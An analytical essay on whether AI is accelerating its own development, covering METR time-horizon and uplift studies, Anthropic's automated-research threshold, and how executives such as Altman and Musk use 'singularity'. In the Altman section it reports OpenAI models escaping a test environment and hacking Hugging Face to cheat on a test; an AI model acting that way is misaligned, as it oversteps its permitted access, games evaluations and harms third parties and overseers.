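In another test, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem, which had a clear measure of success, and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

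Autonomous succession would require AI to choose the problems too. To test this judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

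Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with people, though it still relies on one Claude model grading another.

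Anthropic writes of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. It thinks the evidence points towards a future in which AI development is largely automatic but people still set directions and judge results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used a similar description when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the newsletter Latent Space, he called the model the automated AI research intern that he had wanted. Interns work for somebody, so the comparison suggests that the model does research under human direction at most.

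Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. They answer that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work. This is a strong argument for faster research but a weaker one for an intelligence explosion, because choosing problems, which people would still do, would become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

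Clark expects AI to take over the remaining part soon. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at above 60%. He described a system that somebody could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would then do so entirely on its own. His estimate does not cover how much better the successor would be or whether later ones would come faster, though he separately told Axios that he expects the trend to accelerate.

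### How long a task AI can finish

Outside the companies, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

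The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can handle, not how long the model can keep working. Anthropic blurs this distinction by writing that METR found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

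Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about 12 hours a year after that. METR's tasks then became too easy, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

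At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023, or sevenfold growth a year. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 was about 196 days, or less than fourfold growth a year. The falling doubling time is uncertain evidence of acceleration, because METR changed the tasks between the estimates and a doubling of task length does not represent a fixed gain in ability.

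In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the second problem with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

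In the Claude figures, the horizon grew about 22-fold from March 2024 to March 2025, from 4 to 90 minutes, and eightfold in the following year. Progress slowed by that measure, but the gain in ability may well have been larger in the second year, because much of the first year's growth was in the range where extra length added little difficulty. Beyond 30 minutes, the horizon grew threefold in the first year and eightfold in the second. As with the exponent p in the growth model, whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale.

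What a week-long horizon means for AI research depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. Most of METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work for an experienced employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

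Figures from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI task horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations, which infer horizons from general benchmark scores, so his comparison does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

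A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons for real research work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the extrapolated level about a year and a half late. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on the trend. If that continues, horizons for real work will keep falling further behind the extrapolation.

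Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when people graded their work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

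A system that scores 82% can still save an employee a great deal of time, so the Epoch results are compatible with large gains from assistance. They are harder to reconcile with AI systems developing their successors autonomously, because a system that prefers its own work to better work by others would be a poor judge of which experiment to trust, and those errors could carry over from one generation to the next. However, Epoch's tasks differ from training a frontier model, and an AI company can choose research problems with clearer scores.

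### How much faster research goes

Task tests measure what AI can do on its own, but not how much it speeds up a company's research. The simplest way to find that out is to ask the staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

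There is good reason to distrust such answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial from early 2025 in which software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the model in question posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

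An experiment avoids some of these problems. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It was also a pilot with a single task, of the kind that AI does best.

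None of these methods measures how fast a company's models are improving overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to do this, because Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

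Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's benchmark index, which depends on models the company has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models' scores rule this out.

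If the doubling is real, researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose better algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth and extra computing power the rest. If algorithms now improve m times as fast while computing power grows as before, a doubling of the overall pace requires:

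s·m + (1 − s) = 2

The value of m is 3 when s = 1/2 and 2.5 when s = 2/3. Cotra suggests about 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and the share due to AI are both uncertain.

Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing power. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experiments then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times today. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, though self-reports are weak confirmation.

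The square root matters because it lets extra labour partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, extra labour cannot do this, and no amount of it could have doubled the pace without more computing power for experiments.

Cotra argues that the gains could compound extremely quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a company that doubles its pace and then holds it steady has accelerated only once, and one year at about double speed is not enough to tell whether the pace will keep rising. Holding the new pace would still be some evidence of compounding, because ideas get harder to find and AI would have to contribute more and more to offset that.

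### The point at which Anthropic's policy applies

The estimate of twice the earlier pace matters in practice because Anthropic's safety rules use the same number. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company or law requires added safeguards. As Cotra describes it, the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 is based on the speed of progress rather than any particular skill. It is met only if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

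Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold may or may not have been met. The policy partly allows for this uncertainty, because it requires only an expectation of doubled progress.

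Suppose a company makes a year's usual progress in ten weeks. That is 5.2 times the usual pace, far above Anthropic's threshold, so it meets the first condition. It would also meet the second if AI agents had done most of the research while computing power grew at its normal rate, but not if the company had just opened vast new data centres and its researchers worked much as before.

"Usual" also needs a fixed meaning. Suppose it meant the previous year's pace, and AI had already doubled that pace. Making a year's progress in ten weeks would then require more than ten times the rate before AI helped. Anthropic's fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as fast research becomes normal.

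By Cotra's method, making a year's progress in ten weeks, or 5.2 times the old pace, would require algorithms to improve roughly 7 to 9 times as fast as before. That would take about 50 to 90 times as much research labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI that only assisted human researchers could hardly supply that much, so this pace would be strong evidence that AI was doing most of the research, although people might still be choosing its direction.

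The company would not necessarily have to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recounts that Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026, dropping a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The revised policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Matching rivals would be a weak safeguard in the ten-week case, because a company moving five times as fast as usual would probably be well ahead of them and might face dangers they had not yet encountered.

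Transparency would help more if outsiders could keep up. METR published its review of the risk from Anthropic's July models on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after the date the review covers. If Anthropic were making a year's usual progress every ten weeks, it would have made more than a year and a half of progress in that time.

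## How company leaders use the word

Anthropic's threshold for automated research specifies what to measure and what to compare it with, so someone with the right data could check whether the company has crossed it. Company leaders who talk about the singularity are seldom that specific. This mattered less when they meant something decades away, but since 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, have applied the word to the present, and other people should be able to check such claims.

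### Courses, a job at Google and a $100 billion fund

Kurzweil helped turn the idea into a business. In September 2008 he founded Singularity University with a group that included, according to NASA, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the director of the agency's Ames research centre in California. It had no accreditation and, according to *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013), "doesn't actually teach" the singularity. About 80 investors, entrepreneurs and others had committed up to $12,000 each for seven days of an executive programme. A ten-week graduate course cost $25,000 and drew 2,400 applications for 80 places in one year, according to the Mail & Guardian.

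The executives were paying to hear about accelerating change. Diamandis warned that billion-dollar companies were "folding overnight", which would alarm a manager even if machines never became smarter than people. Singularity University still recruits leaders this way. On its website, it promises 20,000 years of technological change in the next 100 years, which it describes as twice the distance from the birth of agriculture to the birth of the internet. Kurzweil calculated his own figure using the rate of progress in 2000. Progress was far slower for most of the time since farming began, so the advertisement understates his forecast.

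Kurzweil joined Google in 2012. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives his title there as "AI Visionary". The job made the idea of the singularity more respectable, but hiring him didn't commit Google to his predicted dates.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, predicted in a February 2017 speech in Barcelona that computers would exceed human intelligence within three decades. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that Son had bought the British chip designer Arm to profit from the growth of AI. "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM," he said of his 30-year vision (Fortune, 2017). He also used the forecast to explain his $100 billion Vision Fund: "That's why I'm in a hurry – to aggregate the cash, to invest" (*The singularity is coming, says SoftBank CEO*, Newstalk, 2017).

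Journalists who covered the speech explained the word in different ways. VentureBeat (2017) described the singularity as the time when machines become smarter than humans. Newstalk added that AI would start improving itself at an exponential rate. Pressman, recalling a prediction Son had made the year before, described AI fusing with human society. They also gave different figures for the gap between machine and human intelligence. Pressman reported that Son predicted a computer with 1,000 times the IQ of an average person, while Fortune's other report gave an IQ of 10,000 against a human 100, which is 100 times. Neither figure means much, because IQ tests rank people against one another and no test could produce a score of 10,000.

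Son's case for buying Arm hardly depended on the singularity. He also expected the company to deliver about a trillion chips for connected devices over 20 years, and if it did, the purchase could pay off even if machines never became more intelligent than people.

By 2026 Son was using a different term with investors, artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) writes of making SoftBank the leading platform provider for ASI. In *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, Alex Clavel (2026) writes that ASI is "quickly becoming a reality". ASI is an easier subject for an annual report than the singularity, a break in human history, because a company can build and sell ASI.

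### Altman's three statements

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and that December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, the December statement contradicts the July one, because it places the singularity in the future. He may have changed his mind or meant something different each time, so it helps to compare each statement with the three meanings of the word: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion.

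The 2025 essay fits accelerating change best. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes exponential growth fairly, but it is equally true at every point on the curve. If capability doubles every year, the next ten years will multiply it by 1,024, and so did the last ten. As with Kurzweil's "knee", Altman cannot tell from the curve alone that a takeoff has started.

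Altman also uses the event horizon differently from Vinge. Vinge used it to mean that people cannot see what lies beyond, whereas Altman says he is past the horizon and then makes forecasts. He expected AI systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He does write that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but that is a modest limit on prediction, about ten years off. The physics would support another reading, because a traveller falling into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the horizon but can't go back. This would fit Altman's remark that the approach of superintelligence had been "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

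Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean something else, the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that new research suggested he might be right. Altman was more careful, calling the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceding that it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. It is what the previous section called assistance. His evidence was that scientists said they were two or three times as productive as before, but METR's trial with software developers gave reason to distrust such self-reports.

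The word "gentle" drew a separate objection from Zvi Mowshowitz. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman does list the need to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people really want. But most of his reassurance is about how the change will feel to the people living through it, and people can lose the ability to direct AI systems even if the change is smooth.

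Altman's July 2026 statement is harder to assess because it gives so little detail. On the podcast Relentless, he said he was now in the moment that he and his colleagues used to joke about over lunch, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC News described the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Altman was right if he meant that AI was helping to build better AI, though that had been true for some time. He may have meant that AI was doing this work by itself, but two months later OpenAI's chief scientist was still comparing the company's newest model to a research intern.

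Days before the remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, says that escaping was only part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

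Jackson at least offers a criterion, and by it the singularity had not arrived. But he describes loss of control, which is separate from all three meanings. Good's ultraintelligent machine could set off an intelligence explosion while remaining docile, and a machine that never improved itself could still escape. The journalists connected the hack with the singularity. Altman doesn't mention the singularity in the remarks the two outlets quote.

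Altman made the latest and clearest of his three statements on a podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an episode released on 6 December 2026. He agreed with "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco, that the singularity was close. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman expected the next generation of models to invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps space elevators or nanobots. He thought the order of the inventions would be very unpredictable, though "the trend seems certain". His use of the word combines accelerating change with a limit on how well the details can be predicted.

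Altman came closer to Vinge's meaning when he talked about control. He wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he also spoke of the moment when "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as still to come. In these remarks, the intelligence explosion and the point beyond which people can't predict the future are both still ahead, and people could still decide how to approach them.

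The most charitable interpretation is that Altman meant the start of a long acceleration when he used the word in 2025, full recursive self-improvement in December 2026, and something in between in July 2026. Each statement is then defensible, but only because the word's meaning changed. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Someone who heard only "we're in the singularity" would not know which claim to check.

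### Musk's year of the singularity

Musk used the word more often than Altman in 2026, and applied it to more things. In early January he said on a podcast with Diamandis that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon because it was "a point of no return" (LaPresse (2026)). A few weeks later at Davos, according to PPC Land, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. So he thought the singularity had begun before AI reached either point, although LaPresse's account of the podcast describes it as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence.

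On 31 January, Musk described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, as "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, points out that people may have written some of the most sensational posts, or prompted bots to write them. Even if bots had written everything, an active forum is not evidence that they were designing better bots. Musk added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That is true, but it has been true throughout human history, so it is not evidence that a singularity has begun.

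In July, Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post on X about the latest progress in AI that mentioned the Hugging Face hack. On 22 November he used "Welcome to the Singularity" in two messages, both quoted in a forum post of the same name (srmanuel, 2026). In one he declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". In the other he said a new version of Tesla's driving software was 25 times safer. Much safer driving software would save many lives, but it wouldn't need to design its successor, make the future unpredictable or speed up any other technology.

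If "singularity" can describe a busy forum, a hack and a safer car, it can probably describe any AI advance. Musk's Davos forecasts are more useful because they have dates, but they too need a definition, in their case of "smarter than any human". AI systems have proved mathematical results that had defeated the best mathematicians, yet the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so whether AI meets Musk's description depends on which test he means.

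### What other leaders say instead

Other leaders mostly choose different terms, which let them make some promises and avoid some questions.

| Term | Who uses it | What they promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal superintelligence | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | An assistant that helps each user reach their own goals | Whether users can direct something far cleverer than they are |
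| Humanist superintelligence | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits | How anybody would enforce the limits |
| Powerful AI | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Decades of scientific progress in a few years | How far beyond that the process goes |
| AGI | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Human-level ability by a rough date | What happens after that date |

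Zuckerberg and Suleyman both put a reassuring adjective before an alarming noun, in "personal superintelligence" and "humanist superintelligence". I. J. Good's hopes for an ultraintelligent machine depended on its being docile. The two adjectives imply that this condition has already been met. But "humanist" can also state a design goal, and critics can hold a company to a goal it has announced.

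A leader can avoid the word and still hold the idea. Fisher and Severini argue that Suleyman distances himself from believers in the singularity in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, but keeps their main assumptions. He too expects technology to keep growing exponentially until it becomes almost impossible to control.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei said he chose his language to avoid "sci-fi baggage", which he thought made people take visions of the future less seriously and brought in unstated assumptions about what kind of future was desirable. Barkett (2026) replies in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that this changes the wording more than the ideas. Amodei's main forecast is 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, or roughly ten times the usual pace. He is also open to the "perhaps absurd-sounding" idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period. That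 would be 100 to 200 times the usual pace, while Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in a century averages 200 times.

Barkett is right about how radical Amodei's forecast is, but how it is presented also matters. Amodei names a field and a rate of progress, and he lists things that might slow it down, such as the speed of experiments and the need for data. Biologists can argue with him about each of these, but it is difficult to argue in the same way about whether the singularity has arrived.

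AGI looks like the most definite term because people attach dates to it. Legg estimated in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes Hassabis's assertion in June 2025 that it "will begin to happen in 2030". Both have since become more confident. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, and Digg reported in November that Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

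A predicted date for AGI is only as informative as the definition of AGI behind it. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, which a company could reach by selling enough of a fairly ordinary product. Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is demanding and has a clear result. But leaders who talk about AGI can still make far-reaching predictions. Hassabis has also said that if AGI cures diseases and finds new energy sources, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

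### The charge of promotion

Critics object that company leaders who talk about the singularity gain when investors believe them, that nobody can test their claims, and that they make one future look inevitable. People often treat these objections as one, but each needs a different answer.

There is plenty of evidence of company leaders' financial interest. Musk announced that humanity had entered the singularity just as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. SoftBank's Vision Fund segment made about $46 billion in investment gains in the year to March 2026, almost entirely because OpenAI's valuation rose (Quartz, 2026). Electrek (2026) accused Musk of using claims about AGI to associate Tesla with the AI boom while its car sales were falling for a second year. It also listed his missed forecasts, including a 2024 prediction that AGI would arrive by 2025.

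When a person has an interest in a claim being believed, their word deserves less weight. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a chief executive would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the executive make the claim should then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only about 53%. If the executive would make the claim only 10% of the time if it were false, the reader's confidence should rise to 90%. The executive's interest doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and it doesn't weaken evidence that other people can check, such as METR's experiments.

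Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, make a similar point about warnings of danger. They propose a camp for people who think both that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. "The two are not mutually exclusive," they write. The same goes for optimistic claims. Son may have believed his forecast and also wanted to raise money for his fund. He probably did believe it, since he spent $32 billion on Arm.

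*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". By that definition, a critic has to show that a statement is exaggerated before calling it hype.

A stronger complaint is that nobody can test the claims. Belsunces Gonçalves calls talk about AGI "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilization set so far in an undefined future that they are nearly impossible to verify now. In this account, the vagueness helps promoters because a promise with no date can keep attracting investment long after an ordinary product would have disappointed its buyers. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that forecasts shift, often in line with funding cycles and competition.

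This describes Musk's record on AGI fairly well but Legg's badly, since Legg's estimate has hardly moved in fifteen years and its date is now close. Altman is somewhere in between. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then would be late 2032. His 2025 essay made two forecasts that were easier to check. The first was that AI systems would produce new insights in 2026, and they did, most plainly in mathematics. The second, about robots, has another year to come true.

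The newest claims, that the singularity has already arrived, have a different weakness, which is that the speakers haven't said what they mean by it. They could easily do so, and because the claims are about the present, nobody would have to wait decades to test them. Altman could name a rate of progress and a baseline, as Anthropic did for its threshold, and publish OpenAI's figures. Until someone does this, listeners can learn more from "we're in the singularity" about how Altman feels than about what OpenAI's models can do.

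Barkett develops the complaint about inevitability by comparing Amodei's essay with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published a few weeks earlier. Altman places AI at the end of a series that runs from the Stone Age through farming and industry, and writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age" is paved with computing power, energy and human will. He sums up years of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett is wrong to call this a passive construction, but the underlying point is sound, because the sentence leaves out the people who decided to spend a great deal of money and could have decided otherwise. Amodei suggests that AI would help humanity arrive sooner at the rule of law and democracy, "where humanity was already headed".

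The quotation from Amodei is weaker evidence than Barkett suggests, because Amodei qualifies the claim in the same passage with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether they persuaded readers. Some investors will read such essays as sales talk and discount them. Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability may help support a company's valuation, but thinks its more lasting effect is to establish the company as the natural steward of everyone's future.

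Predictions of inevitable acceleration are much older than these companies. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal production, concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also trusted their curves too much. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who calls the transformation certain has to show that machine intelligence is possible, that the past is a good guide to the far future and that exponential growth will continue. It is much easier to argue that the transformation is merely likely.

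They also explain how believing that a race is inevitable could cause one. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down while the other races. If p is the probability that the rival races, slowing down is worth 3(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Slowing down is better only when p is below one half. Both companies would prefer that neither raced, but if enough people convince them that a race will happen anyway, both will race.

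The result depends on what the companies want. If racing alone were worth 4, each company would race whatever it believed about the other, and talk of inevitability would make no difference. So the complaint is most serious if the leaders mean what they have said publicly about preferring a slower pace. In September 2026 Amodei argued that the industry should slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within days. In December Altman proposed limits on self-improvement in the same interview in which he said that the singularity was near. These calls for a slowdown and for limits suggest that the leaders think people can still change what is coming.

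## What companies tell investors

A chief executive can talk about the singularity on a podcast without defining it, but the law is stricter about the documents a company writes for investors. In the United States, a company files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, before it first sells shares to the public, and files annual reports afterwards. Both include a section on risk factors, where the company must describe the dangers to its business.

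### Why the lists are long

A company has to disclose risks that are material, which in US law means a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the likelihood and the size of the damage, so a small chance of losing everything can be material. But the damage has to affect the investment. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, for example, becomes a risk factor when it could hurt the company through lawsuits, new rules or lost customers, regardless of how many patients it harms.

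Investors who lose money can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a material fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company's lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that leaving out a danger will lead to a successful $1 billion claim, the omission has an expected cost of $1 million, while a paragraph of warning costs almost nothing. Lawyers are especially careful with initial public offerings, because these aren't covered by a law that protects companies' forecasts when they come with proper warnings.

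In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that its users' data might be misused when it already had been. The SEC has also fined companies for "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI does.

A general warning is weak evidence of what a company believes, since its lawyers would probably have added it anyway. Details the company would have preferred to keep quiet are better evidence.

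### What ordinary companies report

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. Most of the increase came after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

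In the 2024 reports, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, and only 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers would use AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more serious.

The rise was even steeper among the largest companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of large US listed companies disclosed an AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The companies most often cited damage to their reputation. The Autonomy Institute, a think tank, counted 380 firms that had added or expanded descriptions of AI risks in their filings.

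Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 reports to find out what the warnings were about. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and another 20 at random from those that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences. The average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on harm to society and 2 on reputation. The Conference Board's result can still be right, because a company needs only one sentence about its reputation to count.

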